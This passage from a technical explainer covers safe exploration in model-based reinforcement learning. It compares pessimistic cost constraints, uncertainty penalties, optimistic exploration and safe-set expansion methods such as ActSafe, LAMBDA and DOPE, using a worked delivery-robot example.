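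In the delivery robot's imagined rollouts, a slide towards the edge could therefore turn into normal driving after a few steps. A rule that stops rollouts when disagreement is high would have to trigger before then.

The code may also leave out the hazard. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. They also note that two situations can be identical for predicting reward but differ in safety. An ensemble does not help here because all its members start from the same code.

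## Treating uncertainty as possible danger

Discarding unreliable rollouts stops an agent from learning from them, but the agent still needs a way to decide whether to take a route that its models disagree about. A pessimistic agent counts a route as safe only if it would be safe under every model that the data still allow.

### The worst plausible model must meet the budget

Let $J_c(\pi, f)$ be the expected cost of policy $\pi$ in a world with dynamics $f$, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the calibrated model set. The pessimistic constraint is

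$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

With a Gaussian process, $\mathcal{M}$ contains every $f$ that stays within $\beta\sigma$ of the mean prediction at all states and actions, where $\sigma$ is the epistemic standard deviation. A larger $\beta$ widens the set.

The safety proof takes one line. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains the real dynamics $f^*$, then

$$J_c(\pi, f^*) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi, f) \;\le\; d$$

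because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value for any member. As and colleagues use this argument in their proof for ActSafe. Their set contains the real dynamics in all episodes at once with a chosen probability, say 95%, so the policies that pass the test meet the budget throughout training with that probability. The constraint still limits only expected cost, so it allows an occasional accident if the budget does.

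Suppose five models predict that the delivery robot will fall on the edge route with probabilities of 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. The mean is 0.026, within the budget of 0.05. The worst case is 0.10, twice the budget, so a pessimistic robot avoids the edge route even though four of the five predictions are within the budget.

The guarantee fails if the real dynamics are not in the set of models. If the robot would really fall on one trip in five, even the most pessimistic of the five models underestimates the danger by half. The robot still rejects the edge route, but only because 0.10 exceeds its budget. With a budget of 0.15, it would accept the route and fall more often than the budget allows. If every model overlooks the loose panel, the worst-case estimate is as wrong as the mean. In ActSafe's image-based version, the set contains only the networks in an ensemble, and almost certainly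 none of them matches the real world exactly.

### Looking for the worst model

A Gaussian process allows infinitely many models, and the agent would have to find the most dangerous one for every policy it considers. Wendl and colleagues call this search intractable.

One shortcut is to try a few models. LAMBDA, the agent that Huang and colleagues compared with SafeDreamer, draws five plausible models and simulates the same policy in each (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022, *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*). It then uses the highest predicted cost for the safety constraint and the highest predicted return for the task, even if they come from different models.

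Five models can easily miss a danger. If one in ten plausible models predicts a fall, there is about a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) that none of five randomly drawn models will predict it. Drawing 50 models reduces that chance to 0.5% but requires ten times as many rollouts.

### Adding a penalty for uncertainty

The usual substitute needs only the average model. The agent adds a penalty of $\lambda\sigma$ to the predicted cost of every imagined step, so a step with an uncertain outcome has a cost even if the model predicts no harm.

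The penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, were concerned that a policy would exploit the model's errors in unfamiliar places, where no new experience would ever correct them. They subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$$

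Here $u(s,a)$ is an upper limit on the model's error for that step. A related method, MOReL, ends an imagined rollout when the ensemble's predictions differ widely. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes MOReL's model as otherwise similar to MOPO's. Yu and colleagues prefer a penalty because it lets the policy take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

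MOPO subtracts its uncertainty penalty from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. ActSafe adds the penalty to the cost instead, so extra reward cannot make up for exceeding the cost budget.

### Why the penalty can cover the model's errors

Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return in the model never exceeds the real return. The same argument works for costs. Let $V_c(s)$ be the real expected cost from state $s$ onwards, and let $u(s,a)$ be the largest error in the model's probability for any outcome of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

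1. At each imagined step, compare the average of $V_c$ over the model's next states with its average over the real next states. The difference is the error that this step introduces into the long-run cost.

2. Add up these differences along the imagined path, with discounting. The intermediate terms cancel, and the sum is exactly the gap between real and predicted cost.

3. Nobody knows $V_c$, but if a step can cost at most $c_{\max}$, then $V_c$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Misjudging probabilities by $u$ can therefore change its average by at most $u\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

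4. The error affects only costs after the current step, which adds one more factor of $\gamma$.

The real cost is therefore at most the predicted cost plus a penalty for every step:

$$J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(c_t + \lambda\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,c_{\max}$$

The expectation is over imagined rollouts, so the agent can calculate the right-hand side without acting, provided it knows $u$. If the cost function is also learned, the agent has to allow for errors in it. Wendl and colleagues do so by replacing the predicted cost of each step with the highest cost consistent with the data.

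Step 3 makes the bound safe but loose because it treats every error as if it could lead to the worst possible future. Suppose the robot's models disagree about how fast it will cross the open floor, but none of them predicts a fall. The worst-case cost is 0, yet the penalty still counts the disagreement as danger.

### How large the penalty has to be

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the theoretical $\lambda$ is 99. If the model's probabilities are off by 0.001 at every step, the penalty is 0.099 per step and 9.9 in total. No policy could then meet a budget below 9.9, even if the model predicted no cost.

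The bound is much tighter if the total cost has a known limit. The delivery robot can fall only once per trip, so $V_c$ is never above 1, and without discounting $\lambda$ is also 1. With an error of 0.001 per step, a 30-step trip gets a penalty of 0.03. A route with a predicted risk of 0.01 then counts as 0.04 and passes. If the error is 0.002 per step, the penalty alone is 0.06, so every 30-step route fails.

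Wendl and colleagues measure uncertainty in the predicted state instead of in probabilities, which makes their $\lambda$ larger still:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_w}$$

Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the random noise in the world, and $\bar C$ is an upper bound on the cost of a step. Noise appears in the denominator because a small prediction error matters less when the outcome already varies widely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\bar C = 1$, $n = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma_w = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would add about 59 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1.

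In their image-based experiments, As and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a tunable setting instead of calculating it from the theory, and their paper gives no value for it. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) prove a similar bound that holds for all policies at once, but they also choose $\lambda$ empirically. Wendl and colleagues tried several values on a cart-pole task. Higher values kept the agent within its budget more consistently but earned somewhat less reward.

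A tuned penalty may work well, but the proof applies only if $\lambda$ is large enough and $\sigma$ covers the model's error. If developers tune $\lambda$ by increasing it until the real agent stops violating its constraint, it will violate the constraint during tuning. They can avoid this by tuning in a simulator, but then the value may be too low for the real world.

### ActSafe with and without pessimism

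The clearest evidence that pessimism matters comes from two small simulated tasks in which As and colleagues used Gaussian processes. In one, a pendulum incurred a cost whenever its angular speed exceeded 6, with a budget of 0. In the other, a cart with a pole incurred a cost whenever it moved more than 0.5 from the centre, with a budget of 0.75.

The researchers compared ActSafe with a version that relied only on the average model, and with OPAX, an exploration method that ignores safety. Each agent explored for ten episodes, looking for states where its model was uncertain. It then planned how to swing the pole upright, using what it had learned.

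ActSafe incurred no cost while learning in either task, even though its budget allowed some in the cart task. Both of the other agents violated the constraints, but they achieved higher final rewards than ActSafe. Since the version without pessimism was otherwise the same as ActSafe, the difference in safety is probably due to pessimism.

However, the agents knew the cost function, and both systems have only a few state variables. For each plan, ActSafe also simulated several random trajectories, drawing each next state from the model's range of plausible states, and took the highest total cost instead of searching for the true worst case. The result supports pessimism as a method but doesn't test the guarantee.

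In a further experiment using camera images, the agent practised for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then moved to another with different motor strength and floor friction. Without pessimism and the steep penalty near the budget, it did not always stay safe after the move. Pessimism sometimes reduced reward here too, according to As and colleagues.

LAMBDA shows that pessimism does not make up for an unsafe start. It met the safety budget by the end of training in all six of its Safety Gym tasks, but its safety cost over the whole of training was similar to that of standard methods. It can start from data collected by a random policy, and the paper leaves safety during learning as an open question.

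### Lack of knowledge and bad luck

Pessimism about models is different from an aversion to bad luck. Suppose the delivery robot has crossed the middle route so often that all its models give a 0.04 probability of a fall. The worst case among them is also 0.04, so the route passes. A robot averse to bad luck might still reject it. One common measure of such risk, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth of trips. In a hundred trips, the four falls are all among the worst ten, so the average over those ten is 0.4 falls per trip.

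If the edge route is safe, a pessimistic robot will accept it once it has enough data. However much it learns, the robot that is averse to bad luck will keep rejecting the middle route.

Treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike can reverse a decision. The average risk on the edge route is 0.026, so a robot that averaged its models would rate it safer than the middle route, at 0.04. If the robot used the worst case instead, the edge route's risk would be 0.10 and the middle route would be safer.

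The penalty can also make an agent avoid safe actions if $\sigma$ includes randomness. Yu and colleagues estimate model error from the variance that the learned model predicts, which can be high where outcomes are random but well understood. A robot with this penalty might avoid a slippery floor indefinitely, even after learning how far it slides and that this is never far enough to make it fall.

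### When caution prevents learning

A serious objection to pessimism is that it can stop the agent from changing its behaviour. Uncertainty alone can now keep the agent away from the data it needs, as a false prediction of danger can. Suppose the middle route's real risk is 0.04, but plausible models give estimates from 0.01 to 0.12, so the robot takes the wide route. After a thousand trips, it can predict the wide route precisely, but the range for the middle route may be as broad as before.

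This problem did not arise in the setting MOPO was designed for, where the data are fixed and avoiding an uncertain region does not reduce what the agent can learn about it. Even there, caution can hurt performance. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to match expert performance in practice, even when the recorded data include it. An agent that collects its own data risks both performing poorly now and missing the experience it would need to improve.

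In the LAMBDA paper, As and colleagues acknowledged that pessimism can lead to too little exploration, and they combined it with optimism about reward. That may not be enough because, as Wendl and colleagues point out, the best policy may lie outside the set of policies that pass the worst-case test. If it does, the agent will not find it by searching inside the set for more reward unless the set grows.

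Early in training, the set may even be empty, because the model is still too inaccurate to rule out disaster under any policy. The theory behind ActSafe avoids this by assuming that the agent starts with at least one policy known to be safe. For the delivery robot, that policy could be standing still, but a car in motorway traffic can't safely stop.

An agent freezes less when it can use what it learns in one place to predict what will happen in another. If the robot's slide depends mainly on its speed and load, braking on the wide route also narrows the predictions for the middle route, and the worst case there may fall below 0.05 before the robot ever visits it. If the middle route has a different surface, the robot learns little about it by braking elsewhere and has to gather data deliberately at the edge of what it already knows to be safe.

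## Exploration bonuses within safety limits

To gather data deliberately, an agent needs a reason to go where its model is uncertain. A planner that maximises the average predicted return has none. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, showed this with a hanging pendulum that the agent was rewarded only for swinging upright. They added a small penalty for using the motor, so a gentle push earned less than doing nothing. Without the penalty, random movement was enough to discover the swing. With a penalty weight of 0.1, an agent that planned on average predictions succeeded only sometimes, and at 0.2 it stopped moving.

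The classic remedy is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent picks the policy that would do best in the most favourable model the data still allow:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} J_r(\pi, f)$$

Here $J_r(\pi, f)$ is the expected return under dynamics $f$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the calibrated model set. If the favourable model is right, the agent has found a good policy; otherwise, the attempt produces data that rule the model out. An optimistic agent thus deliberately acts on predictions that may be too favourable, as a policy does by accident when it exploits a model's errors. It relies on real trials to correct those errors, so the approach is worthwhile only if the consequences of the trials are acceptable.

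### Letting the planner choose the outcome

Finding the most favourable model is as hard as finding the most dangerous one. Curi and colleagues made the search practical with an algorithm called H-UCRL, which writes every plausible model as

$$\tilde f(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta, \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction and $\sigma$ the epistemic uncertainty. At every imagined step, the planner chooses an action and also a value of $\eta$, as if it could control the outcome. Suppose the model predicts that the delivery robot will slide 20 cm, with $\sigma = 4$ cm and $\beta = 2$. The planner may then assume any slide from 12 to 28 cm, whichever leads to the highest return. In reality the robot carries out only the action. As data accumulate, $\sigma$ shrinks and the planner loses its freedom to choose.

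Because $\eta$ works like an extra control, an ordinary planner can handle it. H-UCRL was the only method in the comparison that reliably swung the pendulum up at the highest penalty. A simulated running robot also learned faster with H-UCRL than with the alternatives, even without a penalty. But when a robot arm received a steady reward for getting closer to its target, planning on average predictions worked just as well. Optimism helps most when the agent has to do something unrewarding before it can discover a reward.

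Curi and colleagues also bound the regret, which is the total return lost compared with always using the best policy. For Gaussian process models, the bound grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But the bound grows exponentially with episode length, so the guarantee is weak for long tasks.

H-UCRL needs one extra control for every state variable, which becomes impractical for large models. Sukhija and colleagues replace these controls with an exploration bonus. Their agent plans with the average model and maximises $r + \lambda\sigma$, the reward plus a multiple of the uncertainty. If $\lambda$ is large enough, this total is at least as high as the real return for every policy, so the agent is still optimistic. With this method, a real remote-controlled car learned a difficult parking manoeuvre in 20 trials.

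### One uncertainty, two accounts

The exploration bonus adds $\lambda\sigma$ to the reward, and the pessimistic penalty adds $\lambda\sigma$ to the cost. The same quantity therefore attracts the agent and warns it away. Putting both terms into a single reward would not settle the matter, because they would partly cancel:

$$r + \lambda_r\sigma - \lambda_c\sigma = r + (\lambda_r - \lambda_c)\,\sigma$$

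If $\lambda_r$ is larger than $\lambda_c$, the robot seeks out everything unfamiliar, including the platform's edge. If $\lambda_c$ is larger, it avoids everything unfamiliar, including harmless open floor.

A CMDP keeps reward and cost apart, so the agent can be optimistic about one and pessimistic about the other:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}} J_r(\pi, f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{M}} J_c(\pi, f') \le d$$

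The models $f$ and $f'$ come from the same set but can differ. For example, the robot's tyres may grip well in $f$, so it arrives early, but slip in $f'$, so it falls. No real floor behaves both ways, but each estimate is still an upper limit on the real value as long as the set contains the real dynamics.

Suppose that braking on the wide route has taught the delivery robot enough to bring the worst-case risk on the middle route below its budget of 0.05. Its five models now make these predictions:

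| Route | Predicted returns | Mean | Highest | Worst-case probability of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 6 in every model | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 4, 5, 5, 6, 9 | 5.8 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Edge | 4, 7, 9, 10, 12 | 8.4 | 12 | 0.10 |

A robot that obeys the worst-case limit but plans on average returns stays on the wide route, because that route's average return of 6 is higher than the middle route's 5.8. A robot that plans on optimistic returns with no safety limit takes the edge route, where that return is 12. The combined rule excludes the edge route, so the robot tries the middle route, whose optimistic return is 9, compared with 6 for the wide route.

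If the middle route returns 8, the robot gains 2 on every later trip. If it returns 5, the robot loses 1 per trip until the highest prediction drops below 6, and then goes back to the wide route. Optimism about reward can therefore waste some of the robot's time, but it can't raise the risk of a fall above the budget.

However, the rule sends the robot to uncertain places only when they might yield a high reward, and it assigns no value to learning about danger in itself. If the highest prediction for the middle route were 5.9, the robot would never go there, even if the data would help it judge the edge. ActSafe and SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, therefore also reward uncertainty itself within their safety limits.

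### LAMBDA

LAMBDA applies the combined rule to camera images. Its world model is Bayesian, meaning it is a probability distribution over possible networks instead of a single network. Training several full world models would take a lot of computation, so As and colleagues train one and track the average and spread of its weights as they change during training. They draw five sets of weights from a normal distribution with that average and spread.

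Each model simulates 15 steps from every stored starting point, and critics estimate the return and cost after that. The combined rule uses the highest return and the highest cost, and an augmented Lagrangian like the one in SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag then adjusts the policy.

LAMBDA stayed within the safety limit of 25 per episode in all six Safety Gym tasks, which none of the three standard methods in the comparison did. Its average reward was 1.53, on a scale where an agent that ignores safety scores 1. The best of the standard methods, constrained policy optimisation, averaged 0.70 and exceeded the limit in every task.

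Most of that lead comes from one task with a four-legged robot, where LAMBDA scored 5.40 and the others scored below zero. On the remaining five tasks, LAMBDA averaged 0.75 and constrained policy optimisation averaged 0.98. Two Lagrangian methods are a fairer comparison because they came much closer to the budget, and they averaged 0.38 and 0.17 on those tasks.

LAMBDA trained for only 1 or 2 million steps, while the Lagrangian methods needed at least 10 million. Its safety cost per step was similar to theirs, so its total was lower, though still between about 34,000 and 92,000 units per task. Averaged over the six tasks, it incurred 36 units per thousand training steps, more than the budget allows for an episode of that length.

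As and colleagues also tested a version that averaged the five models' estimates instead of taking the highest ones. It found less safe and less successful policies overall and failed completely at a button-pressing task. This supports the combined rule, but the change removed optimism and pessimism together, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

LAMBDA failed to learn one of the six tasks, in which a robot pushes a box to a goal, because the box hid the goal from the camera. The safety constraint was not the cause, since the version without it also failed. With a partly transparent box, LAMBDA solved the task within its budget.

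### Guarantees for small problems

Proving that an agent stays safe while it learns is easier when the problem has few states and actions, because the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed agents that are optimistic about everything, including whether they will stay within budget. Such agents exceed the budget while they learn, but their total excess cost over $K$ episodes grows only at a rate of roughly $\sqrt{K}$, so quadrupling the number of episodes about doubles the total excess.

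The total excess risk depends on whether safe trips can offset risky ones. Suppose the delivery robot alternates between a route with a fall risk of 0.10 and one with no risk. Its average risk is exactly the budget of 0.05, so a sum that allows offsets stays near zero. A stricter sum that counts only the excess grows by 0.05 every second trip. Efroni and colleagues could bound the stricter sum for two of their algorithms, but only the sum with offsets for the two based on Lagrange multipliers.

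DOPE, short for doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration, aims for no excess in any episode. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, let the agent choose the most favourable plausible model and add an exploration bonus on top, but they also raise the estimated cost of every step:

$$\bar c(s,a) = \hat c(s,a) + b_c(s,a) + H\,b_p(s,a)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the average cost observed so far and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The term $b_c$ is the uncertainty about the cost, and $b_p$ is the uncertainty about where the action leads. Both uncertainties shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits, so after a hundred visits each is about a tenth of what it was after one.

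Choosing a favourable model is risky because the model may also make a policy look safer than it is. The higher cost estimate compensates for this, as the uncertainty penalty on cost does. The term $H\,b_p$ covers the model's errors about where actions lead, and $b_c$ covers errors in the estimated cost, so if a policy's total $\bar c$ is within the budget, its true total cost is too.

For example, if the risk of a fall is 0.01 under the chosen model and the uncertainty terms add up to 0.03, DOPE counts the risk as 0.04. The real risk can't exceed 0.04 unless the real dynamics lie outside the plausible set.

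The exploration bonus has to be strong enough to overcome this caution. Written for a reward that the agent maximises, it is

$$\frac{H}{d - d_b}\,\big(3\,b_c(s,a) + H\,b_p(s,a)\big)$$

where $d_b$ is the expected cost of a baseline policy that the agent knows to be safe from the start. In one test, with $H = 6$, $d = 3$ and $d_b = 0.6$, uncertainty about where an action leads counted 2.5 times as much in the bonus as in the cost.

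Until some policy is sure to pass this test, DOPE uses the baseline policy, for a number of episodes that grows in proportion to

$$\frac{S^2 A H^4}{(d - d_b)^2}$$

with $S$ states and $A$ actions. With a chosen high probability, every policy it uses, from the first episode to the last, meets the budget on expected cost. Its regret grows in proportion to

$$\frac{S H^3}{d - d_b}\sqrt{AK}$$

so the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

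The guarantee requires a long waiting time. In that small test, with three states and two actions, the first formula gives about 4,000 episodes. Suppose the delivery robot's platform has 100 positions, with four actions, trips of 30 steps, a budget of 0.05 and a baseline risk of 0.01. The formula then gives about 20 trillion trips. This number covers the worst case. A robot that uses what it learns in one place to predict another would need far fewer trips, but DOPE treats every state separately.

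In simulations of the three-state problem and of a media player that must limit its use of a fast connection, DOPE never exceeded the budget on expected cost. Its regret levelled off much sooner than that of OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee. OptPess-LP gave a bonus for uncertainty but did not choose a favourable model, and it stayed with the baseline policy for very long periods. Bura and colleagues conclude that choosing a favourable model, DOPE's second form of optimism, prevents pessimism from stalling the agent.

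In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) later reduced the factor $H^3$ in the regret bound to $H^{2.5}$. They also fixed a small gap in the original proof, which requires that the penalty never increase as data arrive.

### The case for optimism about cost

In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) argue that caution about cost can prevent an agent from ever finding the safe solution. They demonstrate this in a simulated maze with two paths to a goal. The short path usually costs 2, but 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long path always costs 4. The average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes must not exceed 5, so only the long path is acceptable.

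A standard risk-averse learner often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and so never explored it enough to learn the true cost. Their method, ORAC, explores using a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. It has no world model and gets both estimates from the disagreement between several critics. If the critics' estimates for the cost of the long path range from 4 to 8, ORAC uses 4 and tries the path. ORAC is optimistic only when collecting data, and the policy it trains for later use remains risk-averse.

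With a 15% chance of a guard, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs, while the standard risk-averse learner found it in six. With a 10% chance, ORAC found it in eight runs and the standard learner in three. The researchers had also added a small reward along the long path because early agents failed to explore it.

ORAC's benefit was smaller in other tasks. One was a Safety Gym task with buttons and a limit of 10 on the average of the worst half of outcomes. ORAC scored 9.6 and the standard risk-averse learner scored 11.9, but the results varied a good deal between runs. In a simulation of a building's energy supply, ORAC improved the reward by about 8% while staying within the limit on uncomfortable indoor temperatures.

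These figures all describe the finished policies. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safety during exploration, and a later experiment shows how much safety during training can differ from safety afterward. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained agents in a driving simulator for 512,000 steps and counted how often they crashed or left the road. They then tested each finished agent in 2,000 drives. The table gives unsafe events during training, then collisions in the test.

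| Scenario | Standard Lagrangian learner | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,570 / 194 | 3,215 / 97 | 1,665 / 99 |
| Intersection | 1,755 / 33 | 3,589 / 18 | 1,123 / 12 |
| T-junction | 1,965 / 55 | 3,837 / 28 | 1,794 / 21 |

After training, ORAC's agent had about half as many collisions as the standard learner, but during training it had twice as many unsafe events. The trained agent also failed to reach its destination in time in 887 of the 2,000 overtaking drives. Each figure comes from a single training run.

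COX-Q, the method Li and colleagues propose, differed from ORAC in this experiment only in how it explored. When the predicted cost is under the budget, COX-Q moves towards actions that might bring more reward, but only until the average cost estimate reaches the budget. If the estimate is 3, the budget is 5 and each unit of change in the action adds 4 to the estimate, the action may change by at most half a unit. When the predicted cost is over the budget, COX-Q looks for changes that both raise the optimistic reward and lower the cost.

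This control depends on accurate cost estimates. In navigation tasks where costs were rare, the critics underestimated them early in training, and COX-Q exceeded its limit. Li and colleagues found that this bias mattered more in those tasks than the choice of exploration method.

Optimism about cost is easiest to justify when violations are mild, reversible, and frequent enough for the agent to correct its estimate quickly. Examples include leaving a room two degrees too cold for an hour, overusing a fast internet connection, and colliding with something in a simulator. When costs are rare and severe, the estimates tend to start too low, and optimism lowers them further.

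The lowest of the five predicted fall probabilities for the delivery robot's edge route is 0, so a robot that optimistically relies on the lowest prediction takes the route. If the real probability is 0.2, it can expect two falls in the first ten trips. Those falls may be acceptable for the information gained if the robot lands on a mat, but not if people walk underneath.

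## Enlarging the set of policies known to be safe

An agent that pursues only reward can get stuck with a mediocre safe policy. It may choose only from its safe set, which contains the policies that meet the safety budget under every model that is still plausible. If the best policy lies outside this set, the agent can show that policy is safe only with data gathered by running policies inside the set. Once the agent has found the most rewarding policy in the set, it has no reason to gather that data.

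The delivery robot is in this position if even its most favourable model predicts slightly less reward on the middle route than on the wide one. It then never brakes on the middle route, although braking there would show how it slides when it is closer to the edge.

Now suppose the robot makes some trips on the middle route only to collect data. Before these trips, its five models' estimates of the probability of a fall on the edge route range from 0 to 0.10. Afterwards they range from 0.01 to 0.03. The worst case is now below the budget of 0.05, so the edge route enters the safe set. Its average predicted return is 8.4, which soon makes up for the small loss on the middle route.

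If the robot had instead slid further than expected, the predictions might have settled between 0.15 and 0.25, and the edge route would rightly have remained excluded. In both cases, the data change what the robot knows but not the budget.

### How data from inside can admit something outside

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, presented an early algorithm that enlarges a safe set on purpose. Their set contains places instead of policies. The agent knows where each move leads, but not which places are safe. Every place $s$ has an unknown safety value that must not fall below a threshold $h$, and this value can change by at most $L$ per metre. If the data show that the value at $s$ is at least $l(s)$, then another place $s'$ is safe whenever

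$$l(s) - L \cdot \text{distance}(s, s') \ge h$$

With $l(s) = 5$, $L = 2$ and $h = 0$, everything within 2.5 m of $s$ is safe. The agent can take measurements there and extend the safe set again.

A new place must also be reachable through safe places and have a safe way back. Among the places that meet all the conditions, the agent looks for those where a favourable measurement would add new places to the safe set, and goes to the one it is least certain about.

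Turchetta and colleagues tested this with a simulated rover on terrain data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, which included a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could not leave. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. When it went to the most uncertain safe place, ignoring whether a measurement there could enlarge the safe set, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of that area in the same number of iterations. It got stuck without the check for a way back, and it crossed the crater's rim without the safety check.

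Every method of this kind needs some link between what the agent has tried and what it has not. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) prove this for deterministic environments in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*. The set can grow only if the agent rules out some possible outcome of an action outside it, and data from inside the set can rule out such an outcome only if the environment has some form of continuity. For example, if the strip beside the platform's edge could have any surface, no number of trips on the middle route would show that the edge route is safe to try.

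Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between finding the largest safe zone under the current model and improving the model with data from that zone. Each step helps the other until neither can make further progress, a point they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. On classic control tasks, the algorithm reached this equilibrium within a few rounds without violating a constraint. However, the final zone may be smaller than the truly safe one, because safe experiments can leave some uncertainty unresolved.

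### How ActSafe explores

ActSafe applies the same idea to policies and a learned world model. As and colleagues divide learning into two stages, expansion and then reward:

1. The agent starts with at least one policy that meets the budget, for example from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.

2. In each episode of the first stage, it ignores the task. It picks the policy in its safe set whose imagined rollouts pass through the most uncertain states and actions.

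3. It runs this policy in the real environment, updates the model and works out which further policies are now safe.

4. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the task's reward within the enlarged set. It continues to update the model.

The choice in step 2 is

$$\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\;\max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \lVert\sigma_{n-1}(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]$$

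where $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the safe set in episode $n$, $\mathcal{M}_n$ the set of plausible models and $\sigma_{n-1}$ the epistemic uncertainty left by the earlier episodes. Unlike the rover, ActSafe does not ask whether the data could admit anything new. It reduces uncertainty throughout the safe set, which will eventually include the policies at its boundary.

In theory, a new policy $\pi$ enters the set if it is close enough to a policy $\pi'$ that is already there:

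$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

$P_n(\pi')$ is the worst-case cost of the known policy, and $D$ bounds how much the cost could change if the agent switched to $\pi$. If the known policy has a worst-case cost of 0.02 and the budget is 0.05, the rule admits every policy within a distance of 0.03. If more data reduce the worst-case cost to 0.01, the allowed distance grows to 0.04.

These steps can be extremely small, because $D$ is calculated as if every small difference in action could lead to the worst possible cost. For a 30-step trip with a maximum cost of 1 per step, random noise of 0.1 and a next state that shifts by no more than the action does, $D$ is at least 9,000 times the average difference between the two policies' actions. A distance of 0.03 limits that average difference to about 0.000003, or a few thousandths of a millimetre per second if the actions are speeds in metres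 per second.

As and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is hard to apply when states and actions are continuous. Their practical version checks whether each candidate policy's pessimistic cost is within the budget, without keeping a list of safe policies.

### What ActSafe's theorem guarantees

The theorem gives two guarantees that hold together with a chosen high probability. Pessimism keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode, and after enough episodes of expansion, the agent can choose a policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the reachable safe set. This set contains the policies that a given number of expansions would admit if the agent knew every cost to within $\varepsilon$. A better policy may exist outside this set, but the theorem does not cover it.

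The number of episodes $n$ must satisfy

$$\frac{n}{\gamma_n\,\beta_n^4} \;\ge\; \text{constant} \times \frac{(H+1)\,T^6}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of expansions and $T$ the number of steps in an episode. Here $\gamma_n$ is not a discount factor but a measure of how much $n$ episodes can teach the model, and $\beta_n$ sets the width of its uncertainty intervals. Neither shrinks as $n$ grows, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number by at least 64. As a worst-case bound, this says little about how long ActSafe takes in practice.

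The proof needs four assumptions:

- The agent starts with at least one policy that meets the budget.

- Similar states and actions lead to similar next states and similar costs, with a fixed limit on how fast either can change. The policies must also be continuous.

- The random noise in the environment follows the same bell curve at every step, independently of earlier steps.

- The true dynamics are smooth in a sense that matches the Gaussian process, and a number $B$ limits how irregular they can be. This is what makes the model set calibrated.

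The analysis also treats the reward and cost functions as known and bounded.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) examines it in SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller by trying only settings they classify as safe. Engineers may know how strong a motor is or how fast a quantity can change, but according to the paper there is currently no way to derive $B$ from such knowledge. In the paper's experiments, setting $B$ too low led to significant safety violations. Setting it very high as a precaution may make the uncertainty intervals so wide that the algorithm can't explore any further, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains.

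Fiedler and colleagues also point out that implementations of SafeOpt usually replace the theoretical width of the intervals with a constant such as $\beta = 2$, which removes the guarantee. Turchetta and colleagues used this value for their rover because the theoretical one would have made it too cautious. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) partly addresses the problem with an algorithm that deliberately overestimates $B$ from data and has its own safety proof.

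### ActSafe with camera images

Earlier methods that maintained an explicit safe set could handle only policies with a few parameters, such as the settings of a simple controller, whereas ActSafe's image-based policy has 750,000. The image-based version uses an ensemble of Dreamer-type models instead of a Gaussian process, so the theorem no longer strictly applies.

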